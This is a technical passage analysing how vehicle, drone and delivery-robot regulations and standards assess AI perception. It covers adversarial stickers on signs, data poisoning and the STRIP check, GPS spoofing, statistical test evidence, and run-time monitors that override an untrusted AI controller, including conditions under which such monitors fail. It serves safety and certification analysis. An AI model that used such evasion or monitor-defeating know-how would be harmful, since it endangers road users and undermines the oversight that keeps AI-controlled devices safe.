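The next step is to rate the impact. ISO/SAE 21434 recommends rating harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy, each from negligible to severe. The cyclist could die, so the safety impact is severe.

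The feasibility rating adds up points for what the attacker needs, so a higher total means a harder attack. Feasibility is high for totals up to 13, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more. The table shows the scores for three possible attackers.

| What the attacker needs | Team that designs the pattern | One expert with a copy of the network | Person who prints a published pattern |
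|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Several experts: 8 | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | Full: 11 | Full: 11 | None: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Sign within 10 metres of the camera: 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | Ordinary printer: 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
| Risk, with severe impact | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The last row combines impact and feasibility into a risk from 1 to 5. The standard leaves the formula to the user. Kühr and colleagues number each rating from 1 to 4, multiply the two, divide by 16 (the largest possible product), multiply by 5 and round. For the team of experts, severe impact (4) times low feasibility (2) gives 8, so the risk is 8/16 × 5 = 2.5, rounded up to 3.

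The first column matches how Kühr and colleagues scored a published sticker attack, although they rated its impact lower. The other two columns describe the same stickers on the same sign. The risk is in the middle of the scale if the analyst pictures the people who designed the pattern, and at the top if the attacker is the person who put it up. The third attacker depends on someone publishing a pattern that works on this van, which is far from certain. Only one of the umbrella patterns that Xie and colleagues tried worked on commercial drones.

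The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. It could reduce the risk by requiring the van to give way at every junction where either its map or its camera shows a stop sign. The van would then give way at a mapped stop sign even if an attacker hid the sign from the camera. A tester can check this on a closed track, using doctored signs made by someone who knows about the map.

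The requirement has drawbacks. A fake stop sign would still halt the van, and temporary signs at roadworks are not on the map. The map also becomes an asset that needs its own analysis. Finally, the manufacturer collects its reasoning and test results in a cybersecurity case, a structured argument that the van is adequately secure.

### Which attacks the ratings suit

The ratings work well for the attacks the standard was probably written for. Suppose the van's computer has an internet port that its developers forgot to close. A moderately skilled attacker (3 points) needs no inside knowledge or special equipment and can attack at any time, so feasibility is high and the risk is 5. The manufacturer removes the attack path by closing the port, and the authority's tester scans to check that it is closed.

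If the van stores the key that authenticates driving commands in ordinary memory, extracting it might take an expert (6), some inside knowledge (5), specialised equipment (4) and time alone with a van (4). The total of 19 makes feasibility medium and the risk 4. If the manufacturer moves the key to a chip designed to keep it secret, the attacker might need several experts (8) and several custom-built tools (9), which raises the total to 26 and lowers the risk to 1. Another analyst might score these steps a little differently but would still agree that the chip makes the attack harder, and roughly by how much.

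The scales work much less well for the stickers. Kühr and colleagues had to change the scales before they could rate camera attacks. They dropped the points for development time because most of the attacks exploit characteristics of the hardware, which distorted this measure. They also replaced the window of opportunity, which normally describes an attacker's access, with the distance at which researchers had tested the attack. On that distance scale, a remote attack scores 10 points, as if access were nearly impossible. That score makes sense for an attacker who must first break in to feed doctored images to the network, but it would make the forgotten internet port look hard to reach. A manufacturer that used the adapted scale for everything would misjudge its ports, but using two scales would make the results hard to compare.

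The ratings also have no obvious way to account for how often an attack works. A stolen key opens the van every time, while a sticker may work only from certain angles or in certain light. The ratings don't distinguish effort that every attacker must repeat from effort that only has to be made once. Each thief who wants a key from a protected chip has to defeat a chip, but once a team has designed an effective pattern, anyone can print it. Software attacks can also suddenly become easy when someone publishes a tool, but the manufacturer can usually fix the flaw. A neural network's tendency to misread patterns is much harder to fix.

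Kühr and colleagues rated six attacks that used printed images, stickers or solid objects, four as low risk and two as medium. The five physical-world attacks that they rated as high risk all used light, for example by projecting an image or dazzling the camera. This order may well be right today, since dazzling a camera is easier than designing a pattern. But the low ratings rest mainly on the skill and knowledge needed to design a pattern, which matter little once a working one is available online. A manufacturer that copied these ratings would direct the authority's tests away from doctored signs.

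### Harm from a system that works as designed

The van could miss the stop sign even without an attacker, for instance if snow covers half of it. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with failures such as a broken camera, but here nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this one, which arise because a system's design is not good enough for the situation it meets. The standard calls such design shortcomings functional insufficiencies.

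*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides these weaknesses into incomplete requirements and technical limitations. Requirements are incomplete if, for example, nobody specified what the van should do when it cannot read a sign. A network that cannot recognise a sign under snow has a technical limitation. Engineers look for scenarios in which these weaknesses are dangerous, then change the design and repeat the search until no unreasonable risk remains. They mainly try to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. They continue to learn from vehicles on the road after release.

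The standard has weaknesses even when no one attacks the vehicle. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, it depends on developers being able to write complete enough specifications before deployment. For highly automated vehicles, ISO 21448 also suggests turning an acceptable accident risk for the whole vehicle into a performance target for each component, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the guidance on how to do this as vague. Engineers would have to work out for themselves how many stop signs the network may miss. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles more specifically.

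ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats, but engineers can adapt its method to them. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) used the process from an earlier version of the standard to work out which parts of a system fail, and which stay safe, when an attacker compromises some of its sensors.

### How a doctored sign can fall between the standards

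A company can follow both standards and still overlook a doctored sign, as can happen with the patterned umbrella under aviation rules. The safety engineers will consider stop signs with snow, dirt or graffiti on them, but can leave deliberate patterns to the security engineers, who start from the van's own parts and how an attacker could get into them. Regulation 155 defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A road sign is not one of the van's components, so the security engineers may treat stickers on it as vandalism rather than a cyber attack.

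Researchers have divided the subject in a similar way. Kühr and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on the security of vehicle cameras and 35 on their robustness. They found that the robustness papers mostly dealt with weather, lighting and image quality and largely overlooked deliberate attacks.

Some safety measures for snow-covered road signs also protect a self-driving van against stickers meant to fool it. Having the van check its map works against both. Training its neural network on thousands of photographs of snowy signs may prepare it well for winter but still leave it easy to fool with stickers.

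A defender of the present rules could reply that any competent threat analysis would include the doctored sign. Much of Regulation 155 supports this. The risk assessment must cover every threat in Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk", and the regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident. Annex 5 lists the manipulation of information that a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. Like stickers on a sign, the magnet deceives the sensor without any break-in. A footnote also lists the predecessor of ISO 21448, along with ISO/SAE 21434, as an example of what the authority's assessors should know. Kühr and colleagues showed that an analyst can assess a doctored sign with the standard's method.

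The reply is right that a manufacturer should include the sign, and the text gives an assessor good grounds to ask about it. The reply is less convincing about the steps after that. Two competent analysts could rate the stickers at 3 and 5, and the one who chose 3 might accept the risk without breaking any rule. Annex 5 also offers little help with the remedy, since its measure against manipulated sensors is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, and an attacker can put a sticker on a sign without access to the van. The manufacturer must then find another appropriate measure, but neither the regulation nor ISO/SAE 21434 describes a test for one or specifies what result would be good enough.

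An entry in Annex 5 for deceptive objects in a vehicle's surroundings would help, because the authority must refuse approval to a manufacturer that ignores a listed threat. If a threat is not listed, the assessor first has to argue that it is relevant. The regulation's current text dates from January 2025, and work on amending it continued in 2026. The 2026 working papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* mostly concern vehicles built in several stages, converted vehicles and separately approved parts. Britain and Germany also proposed amendments under more general titles, but none of the papers' titles mentions sensors or AI.

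Authorities could make progress without an amendment. Before an authority first grants approvals, it must share its assessment methods and minimum performance levels with the others through a database. The others then have 14 days to comment. One authority could therefore set a minimum performance level for handling doctored road signs, and the others would at least have to consider whether they agreed.

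The table shows how the regulation and the two standards apply to the four attack cases, with the van in place of the drone and the robot.

| Case | Regulation 155 | ISO/SAE 21434 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked control | Lists attacks on servers, keys and remote functions; the authority tests protections | Ratings suit it well | Outside its scope |
| False position | Names false satellite messages; requires the vehicle to verify messages | Can rate it, but the adapted camera scales do not apply directly | Covers poor reception, not imitation signals |
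| Misleading sign | Not listed; arguably an "other relevant risk" | Rating depends heavily on the attacker the analyst pictures | Covers snow and graffiti, not designed patterns |
| Altered model | Lists tampered updates and compromised supplies; does not mention training data | Suits a swapped file better than poisoned data | Covers gaps in training data, not deliberate poisoning |

The measure that Annex 5 lists against a false position is hard to apply to civilian GPS signals, which are unsigned, so the van, like the drone, has to check its position against other sensors. Annex 5 suggests comparing sources of information only as a measure against falsified driving data.

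### Pavement robots and small delivery vehicles

Regulation 155 applies to motorcycles and similar light vehicles (category L), passenger vehicles (M), goods vehicles (N) and trailers (O). Most pavement robots fall outside these categories, so their makers need neither the audit nor the model approval. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation apply to these robots instead.

Small delivery vehicles that use the road are harder to classify. Planète Robots (2017) reported that French law at the time did not expressly ban or allow delivery robots, and that it was unclear whether they counted as motor vehicles for the road or as devices for the pavement. Similar uncertainty had led New Zealand to consider changing its transport laws.

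A French order published on 7 August 2026 puts road-going robots in category L, which covers vehicles with two, three or four wheels, such as mopeds, tricycles and quadricycles (European Union, 2013). Loupia (2026), in *Les robots de livraison autonomes vont bientôt pouvoir circuler sur les routes*, calls the order a first in France for such machines.

Some delivery robots are similar to vans. According to *La France donne son feu vert à l'homologation des robots livreurs* (Leroy, 2026), they can be up to four metres long and carry up to a tonne over tens of kilometres. They may use the road but not the pavement, and people must supervise them remotely. Local authorities choose their zones and routes, within the limits of each vehicle's approval.

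The robots must also comply with the cybersecurity rules for automated vehicles. Regulation 155 covers category L, with a transitional exception for models first approved before 1 July 2029. If a manufacturer can show that it could not have developed such a model under a certified management system, it may instead show that it gave security adequate consideration during development. The exception makes sense for a moped designed years ago. A start-up designing a driverless vehicle today should find it harder to qualify, but the wording does not rule it out. Because a vehicle carrying a one-tonne load can kill a cyclist as easily as a van can, authorities would do well to refuse the exception in such cases.

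Because the routes are fixed, a manufacturer can record every permanent sign on them beforehand, which makes the comparison between map and camera much more reliable than it would be for a van that can go anywhere. But an attacker can also learn the route by following one robot for a day, and then know which signs to alter.

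## Evidence that the AI component works as intended

A delivery robot on a fixed route still relies on a neural network to recognise whatever else is on the road. The approval procedures for products, drones and vehicles all call for evidence that a device's protections work, but they don't specify what counts as evidence about the network itself. EASA has probably worked this out in the most detail. It names drone makers among those its AI rulemaking will affect, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists detecting obstacles on a delivery pad as one use of AI in drones. Suppose the parcel drone has such a detector, a network that determines from camera images whether the landing spot is clear.

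### Why tracing stops at the network

Approval of aviation software depends on tracing. Engineers write requirements for the whole aircraft, break them down into requirements for each program, and write code that meets them. An assessor can trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any line of code back to its requirement. A line that traces to no requirement is a warning sign, because it might do something nobody asked for. For critical software, the tests must also run every line.

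The software that runs the detector would easily pass this inspection, even if its weights were random numbers. It is a fairly short program that multiplies pixel values by weights and adds up the results, and processing a single photograph runs almost all of its code. Whether the drone detects a child lying in long grass depends on perhaps millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that passing requirements down from system to part may not fully describe how a learned system behaves, because the behaviour depends on the data and the learning process.

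EASA proposed a replacement, "learning assurance", in its Concept Paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. EASA defines it as the planned steps that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The learned component must then reach a stated level of performance and cope with new and disturbed inputs. Engineers still trace requirements down to the point where learning begins, and below that they must show that the data, training and tests were good enough.

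*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of a newer draft, reports that EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. The maker cannot identify the rule behind an output, but it can show that the system produced the output under conditions for which it was designed and tested.

Some pilots reject this trade-off. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as saying that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Applied strictly, this would rule out the pad detector and almost any other deep network. EASA wants developers to open the black box "as much as practicable" and to treat whatever they still cannot explain as a risk that the rest of the design must contain. The two disagree about whether good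 test results can replace understanding. For accidental errors, engineers can calculate how far test results can replace it, but that calculation does not hold when someone attacks the system.

### How much authority the AI has

The evidence EASA expects depends partly on how much the AI decides without a person. It has four levels.

| Level | Division of work | Example for the parcel drone |
|---|---|---|
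| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Software sorts old landing photographs overnight |
| 1 | AI assists; a person decides and acts | The detector marks an object on the operator's screen and the operator lands the drone |
| 2 | AI can choose and carry out actions; a person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time | The drone starts to land while the operator watches the video |
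| 3 | AI has full authority; a person safeguards it remotely (3A) or takes no part (3B) | The drone lands by itself, and the operator joins in after an alert or not at all |

An operator who supervises fifty drones cannot watch every landing, so a commercial parcel drone would probably be at Level 3A, for which the rules are least finished. The 2024 Concept Paper covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and also covers Levels 1 and 2. It sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and it applies the AI Act's high-risk duties to aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

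The proposed third issue of the Concept Paper (EASA, 2026) added Level 3 in June 2026. It also added reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. Comments were due by 12 August. The guidance that best fits a parcel drone is therefore a draft, and it would not be binding even in its final form. It can still affect certification, because EASA has already applied earlier concept papers to individual projects through special conditions.

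For Level 3, the blog post describes two substitutes for continuous human supervision. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system replaces the human supervisor. A remote operator can help only if the drone raises an alert, and a detector that misreads a sign with high confidence does not prompt one. The independent system needs its own source of information, because a sign that misleads the detector may mislead any other network that uses the same camera.

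Aviation also grades components by the harm an error could do, from assurance level A (catastrophic) down to E (no effect on safety). EASA said in 2024 that it would initially accept no learned components at level A or B, and only level D for unsupervised learning, which uses data without labels. Engineers can normally assign a lower level to parts that back each other up, but EASA does not allow this within the learned component. If failing to detect a person on the pad could lead directly to a death, the detector in a certified drone would probably need a level that EASA does not yet accept. The designer would have to add a simpler safeguard, such as a distance sensor that stops the descent, so that an error in the network could not kill anyone by itself.

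The 2026 draft may loosen this. According to the blog post, an AI system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for a reduction of one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a good argument for this, because a detector that prevents many accidents should not be kept out of use for lack of paperwork. But the evidence of that benefit would presumably come from records of normal operation. If nobody attacked the drone during that period, the records would be used to justify less scrutiny of a weakness they could not have revealed.

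Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 and 3A before 2035, or at Level 3B before 2050. These dates are more plausible for airliners than for delivery drones, which already fly with little live supervision.

### Operating domain, data and training

The operating domain is the conditions the maker designs the device for. EASA asks for two descriptions of it, one for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component. For the parcel drone, the system's domain might be suburban gardens by day in light wind. For the detector, the maker adds conditions that affect the image, such as height, brightness, wet ground and the kind of surface. Some limits depend on others. For example, the maker might allow landings at dusk only if the detector can confirm a clear pad from below ten metres. The scenarios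 must also include cases where the AI performs badly.

EASA gives geography and weather as examples of operating conditions. A designer who follows these examples could easily leave out a different kind of condition, such as a sign that a stranger has put on a roof. But the designer is free to list "writing in view" alongside rain and glare, and the test data would then have to include such writing.

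The operating domain determines which data the developers need. A domain with four kinds of light, four kinds of weather, five surfaces and three heights has 240 combinations, so 100 images of each combination come to 24,000 images. Adding five kinds of obstacle raises the total to 120,000. A fleet that flies mostly in good weather will rarely record some of these combinations, so the developers have to stage or simulate them, and show that the simulated images resemble real ones.

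According to Halldale, the 2025 proposal would also require organisations to trace where data came from, control its quality and keep the data sets independent of one another. Video can easily break this independence, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can score well on the test by memorising. Tracing each image to its supplier helps after an attack, because the maker can then remove everything a compromised supplier provided.

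During training, the developers adjust the weights until the errors on the training images are small. EASA covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so the detector is not allowed to keep learning from its deliveries. Updates go through a separate change process, which has its own problems.

EASA expects developers to measure performance on both the trained network and the version that runs on the drone. The two can differ because developers often round the weights so that the network runs fast enough on a small computer. An assessor who relied only on results from the trained network would then be approving a slightly different network from the one tested.

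### Tests on new and disturbed inputs

A network can do well on its training images and badly on new ones. The generalisation gap is the difference between its error on the training data and its error in operation. EASA expects applicants to estimate this gap and build a margin for it into the safety assessment.

Suppose the developers hold back 10,000 independent images and the detector gets 100 wrong, a measured error of 1%. A standard calculation for right-or-wrong answers then gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.2%. Hoeffding's inequality, a more general formula that works for any error score between 0 and 1, adds a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n), where n is the number of images. For 10,000 images this is 1.2 percentage points, so the maker would have to assume an error of 2.2%. Cutting that margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million images.

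Developers can also derive a bound from the complexity of the network, without a separate test set, but for large networks such bounds are often too loose to use. EASA anticipates that a bound may leave an applicant with an impractically large margin. The applicant can then constrain the training more tightly to get a better bound, or change the rest of the system to tolerate more errors.

All these figures are averages. The 100 errors might be spread evenly, or most of them might come from a few hundred images of wet tarmac at dusk. In the second case, the detector works very well for most customers but is dangerous for those who land in these conditions. EASA therefore asks applicants to find the parts of the operating domain where errors cluster and to develop remedies, such as prohibiting landings on wet tarmac at dusk.

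The maker must then work out how often errors on images lead to failures of the drone. The detector can report an obstacle that is not there, which wastes a delivery, or miss one that is, which can injure someone. Only the rate of misses belongs in the calculation of harm. The drone might also wait for three images in a row with no detected obstacle before it descends. Misses in successive images are correlated, because the shadow that hides a cat in one frame will usually hide it in the next two. A 1% miss rate per image therefore does not fall to one in a million, as it would if errors were independent. Two networks trained on the same photographs may well miss the same obstacles too, and EASA asks developers to check that the errors of duplicate components are uncorrelated.

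EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further research, so an applicant can follow each step and still have a number whose meaning can be disputed.

In robustness tests, developers add noise, blur or glare to the input, or tilt the camera slightly, and check that the answer stays the same. For small networks and small disturbances, a mathematical proof can sometimes replace these tests. The tests are useful preparation for problems such as dirt on the lens, but they do not cover an attacker who searches for a disturbance that changes the answer.

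### Explanation and monitoring

According to EASA, developers, assessors and accident investigators need detailed explanations of how the network reaches its results, while an operator needs a small amount of relevant information in time to act on it. The parcel drone's operator might see the image with the suspicious object outlined. Engineers might use an explanation to check whether the detector responds to people or only to their shadows. As Sheh and colleagues argue, an explanation can fit the observed outputs and still be wrong, so explanations are better for finding faults than for proving that there are none.

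Records of the detector's input are stronger evidence. EASA wants data recorded for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. The British rules on flight logs do not mention camera images, but the records should include them, because without them an investigator cannot tell whether someone deceived the detector or it simply performed poorly.

EASA expects systems to detect when input data falls outside the operating domain and to respond safely. This is simple for a temperature sensor, where the software compares one number with two limits. It is much harder for images, because no list of limits describes every photograph that resembles the training set. EASA suggests using a separate program to estimate whether an image is unlike the detector's training data. Such a program may flag snow on the lens but miss a printed pattern on a normal roof in daylight, because the image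 may look ordinary.

EASA also asks applicants to define metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods for the years in service. False alarms are easy to count, because the drone does not land and the operator finds the pad empty. Misses are harder to count, since a drone that fails to detect a toy on the lawn and lands beside it records a normal delivery. The maker must therefore have people review a sample of landings, including uneventful ones. Otherwise, the number of reported errors could fall only because misses go unnoticed.

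### Poisoned data and adversarial inputs

The Concept Paper's three information-security objectives specific to AI are that the applicant should identify the AI-related security risks that affect safety, document how it will reduce them, and verify that the protections work. EASA suggests that the applicant could consider data poisoning, "evasion" attacks and "oracle" attacks when identifying the risks. In an evasion attack, small changes to an input greatly change the output. In an oracle attack, the attacker sends many chosen inputs and studies the answers, often to prepare one of the other two attacks.

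This is more specific than any drone rule described earlier. EASA also treats evasion as an information-security risk and applies AMC 20-42, its guidance on unauthorised electronic interaction, to learned components in certified aircraft. A European assessor therefore has firmer grounds than an American one for asking about evasion with a printed umbrella, although the umbrella is not an electronic interaction.

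The wording still leaves gaps. An applicant "could" consider the three attacks, so the list is only a suggestion. The guidance describes evasion as a small change, which fits a subtle pattern better than a large sign with false instructions. Oracle attacks deserve more weight for drones than for airliners, because anyone can buy a camera drone and experiment on it for months.

EASA gives STRIP as an example of a check for poisoning before a model enters service. The tester blends an input image with other pictures and watches the model's output. The output normally changes from blend to blend, but a hidden trigger tends to keep it the same. Like ordinary testing, STRIP fails unless one of the inputs happens to contain the trigger. Checking where the training data came from probably does more to prevent poisoning.

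EASA says that no commonly recognised protection for AI systems has proved effective in all cases, and that their protection may weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology. It concludes that designers should make these systems fail safely when an unforeseen attack succeeds.

| Case | What EASA's guidance adds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked control | Little; ordinary aviation security applies | Evidence about the detector has no bearing on a stolen login |
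| False position | Monitoring for inputs outside the operating domain | A gradual false drift can stay inside the domain |
| Misleading sign | Names evasion attacks and refers to tests with adversarial cases | Signs with words fit the description poorly; no pass mark |
| Altered model | Names poisoning; asks for checks on data and on protections | A trigger that the tester does not know |

### Standards for aircraft and cars

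The aviation industry is writing a detailed standard to support EASA's objectives. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE calls it ARP6983. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) lists the standard as being in open consultation in 2025. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, shows it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on information security for AI has the same target date. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027, so makers of drones that learned to fly by trial and error will have to wait longer for material that covers their method.

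EASA also used EU money to fund research into how applicants could meet its objectives. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis worked together for two years on the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project. EASA (2024) reports that they studied whether data represents the operating domain, how to guarantee generalisation and how to establish robustness. They assessed methods and tools on aviation use cases and proposed a development process for applicants. EASA's announcement of the results gives no minimum amount of data or acceptable error rate, so applicants still have to justify their own numbers, as with the 10,000 images above.

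ISO already covers AI safety in road vehicles with ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard. Like EASA's guidance, it derives requirements for the AI from the safety of the whole vehicle and pays close attention to data. The manufacturer then assembles the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach of the safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so deliberate attacks remain mainly a matter for ISO/SAE 21434. Safety and security teams could therefore still each leave a doctored stop sign to the other.

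A pavement robot is neither an aircraft nor, in most countries, a road vehicle, so its maker can borrow from both documents but does not have to follow either. An assessor who wanted evidence about the robot's network would first have to agree on a method with the maker.

### What failure-free hours prove

Instead of doing all this, a maker may prefer to cite a drone's thousands of flight hours without a failure. Such a record is evidence, and simple mathematics shows how strong it is.

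If failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of no failure in n hours is e^(−rn). The highest rate still compatible with a failure-free record is taken to be the one that makes this probability 5%, which gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. After n hours without a failure, the maker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

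A drone needs about 30,000 test hours without a failure to show that its failure rate is below one in 10,000 hours. A drone with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing those hours without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours.

A hundred drones flying ten hours a day could log 30,000 hours in a month. A fleet of 3,000 pavement robots, about the size of Starship's, could log as many in one day. Stricter targets are out of reach of testing alone. The usual target for catastrophic failures of large airliners is one per billion flying hours. Showing that by testing would take three billion hours, which is 114 years of continuous driving for the same 3,000 robots.

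Makers need fewer tests if they stage the dangerous situation. Suppose the target is for a drone to land on a person at most once in a million landings, and someone is standing on the pad in one landing out of 1,000. To meet the target, the detector must miss no more than one person in 1,000. About 3,000 staged landings with a dummy on the pad and no misses would support that. Testing through ordinary deliveries would take about three million landings.

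The rule of three depends on several assumptions:

- **The test resembles the service.** Hours over flat farmland in June say little about a town in December.
- **The failures are independent and the rate is constant.** A hundred drones that fly the same route in the same weather provide less evidence than their total hours suggest.
- **The device stays the same.** After a change to the network, the earlier hours describe a different device unless the maker can show that the change does not matter.
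- **Someone notices every failure.** A missed obstacle that the drone happens not to hit must count too.
- **The maker reports every attempt.** A drone that fails exactly once in 10,000 hours on average has a 5% chance of passing. If its maker repeats the 30,000-hour test five times and reports only the best run, the chance rises to about 23%.

An honest maker can satisfy these assumptions reasonably well, and an assessor can check most of them from flight logs. The assumptions are also less fragile than they look for accidental failures, because weather and animals do not adapt to the drone.

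### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

An attacker deliberately violates the first assumption. The test estimates how often the drone fails on inputs that occur in normal service, but an attacker chooses inputs because the drone fails on them. A drone that never fails in the test could therefore have almost any failure rate under attack, however many runs the test includes. In the roof experiment by Burbano and colleagues, the simulated drone never failed without the sign but failed in 92% of runs with it.

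The attacker changes the staged-landing calculation in the same way. The maker multiplied a one-in-1,000 chance that someone is on the pad by a one-in-1,000 chance that the detector misses them, which gives one in a million. An attacker who directs the drone to an occupied roof raises the first probability to 1. If the detector were as easy to mislead as the simulated drone, the second would be 0.92. The risk for that landing would then be 92%, even though every figure in the maker's safety case was correct for normal service.

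Passing a test against a sample of attacks is weak evidence that a drone will resist an attacker, who needs only one attack that works. Suppose an assessor prints 300 different attack patterns, shows each to the drone, and finds that none works. By the rule of three, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such patterns work. But if one pattern in 1,000 works, a test of 300 would find none about 74% of the time, while an attacker who tried 3,000 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Attackers with a copy of the network do much better, because they do not have to guess.

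Testers who imitate the attacker's search give better evidence than those who sample patterns at random. They should have a copy of the network, know about its defences and have time to adapt, as Xie and colleagues did when they redesigned their umbrella. The assessor can then record what the testers had, how long they worked and whether they succeeded. No formula converts a result such as "Two experts with full access found no working pattern in six weeks" into a failure rate, but the result does fit the feasibility ratings in a threat analysis, which already cover expertise, knowledge and equipment.

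Six weeks of unsuccessful attacks on a drone lose much of their value as evidence when someone publishes a better method of attack, even if the drone hasn't changed. By contrast, a record of 30,000 flying hours without an accidental failure is still good evidence a year later, as long as the drone and its surroundings stay the same.

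## Limiting what the AI can do while the device is running

Testing cannot rule out that an attacker will find an input that misleads a drone's neural network. But a designer can limit what a misled network does by putting a simple program between the network and the motors, an approach called run-time assurance. The delegated oversight in EASA's draft guidance would need something like this.

### An untrusted controller and a trusted one

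The arrangement has four parts. An untrusted controller, such as a learned navigation policy, proposes each command. A trusted controller is a much simpler program that can do one thing reliably, such as brake and hover. A run-time monitor compares the device's position and speed with a limit, and a switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the motors. The AI flies the drone until the drone gets close to the limit, and then the trusted controller takes over.

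Fighter jets already use this arrangement, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did this without any information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

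### Why the limit holds even when the AI is wrong

A device can be within its limit but already unable to avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the device in a safe state, meaning one from which the trusted controller can still keep it within the limit.

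Before each command takes effect, the monitor calculates where the device would be after carrying it out. If that is still a safe state, the command goes through. Otherwise the monitor substitutes the trusted controller's command, which by definition leads to another safe state. Either way, the device is in a safe state at the next check and at every check after it. This holds whatever commands the AI sends, even if they come from a poisoned network or a random number generator.

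The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The device starts in a safe state.
- The limit concerns something the monitor can measure, such as height, speed or distance to a line.
- The trusted controller performs as well in reality as in the calculation, with the actual wind, brakes and battery.
- The measurements are correct, or their errors are smaller than the safety margin.
- Every command to the motors passes through the switch, and neither the AI nor an attacker can alter or delay the monitor.

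None of these conditions concerns the AI's training data, accuracy or size. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety mechanism therefore gets no harder to check as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat the check when they change that controller. This is a large advantage over trying to certify the network itself.

However, the conditions for this guarantee are hard to meet, and it no longer holds if the real drone differs significantly from the model. Designers can allow for such differences by calculating a range of possible outcomes instead of a single path, but the monitor will then intervene earlier.

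Two limits can also conflict, for example when a drone is about to cross a no-fly line and hit the ground at the same time. Some systems deal with the more critical danger first, so the drone might climb away from the ground and cross the line. An integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but Hobbs and colleagues say this adds a lot of cost and development time.

### Stopping before a no-fly line

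Suppose the parcel drone must not cross a line around an airport. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it starts to brake and a is its deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the drone covers 7.5 metres before braking and 37.5 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore act 45 metres before the line.

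The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If a tailwind cuts the deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs about 64 metres to stop and ends up 19 metres over the line. Each extra second of delay adds 15 metres. A careful designer would assume the worst wind in which the drone is allowed to fly and the longest delay the computer can produce.

Now suppose that false satellite signals make the drone's calculated position 60 metres further from the line than its true position. The monitor acts when the calculated distance is 45 metres, as designed, but by then the drone is already 15 metres beyond the line, and it stops 60 metres beyond it. In the PX4 experiment described earlier, the autopilot accepted a drift of about 11 metres per second, so an error of this size could build up in under six seconds once the receiver accepted the false signal.

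The monitor's code and the brakes worked correctly. A second copy of the monitor on a separate computer would have made the same mistake, because it would have used the same false position. The monitor and the AI may share an input only if an independent source checks it, and the margin must cover the largest error the check can miss. If a comparison with motion sensors and camera images reliably catches position errors above 20 metres, the monitor should act 65 metres before the line instead of 45. Without a check, no margin is large enough, because the attacker can choose the size of the error.

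With the wider margin, customers who live within 65 metres of the line can no longer get deliveries. False signals can also stop a drone that is nowhere near the line. That is much better than a drone over a runway, but it is a nuisance for the operator and gives an attacker an easy way to halt a fleet.

The same rule applies to cameras, so a second network that processes the same image is a poor check on the first. A distance sensor pointed at the ground is a better check because a misleading sign doesn't affect it.

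### The standard practice ASTM F3269

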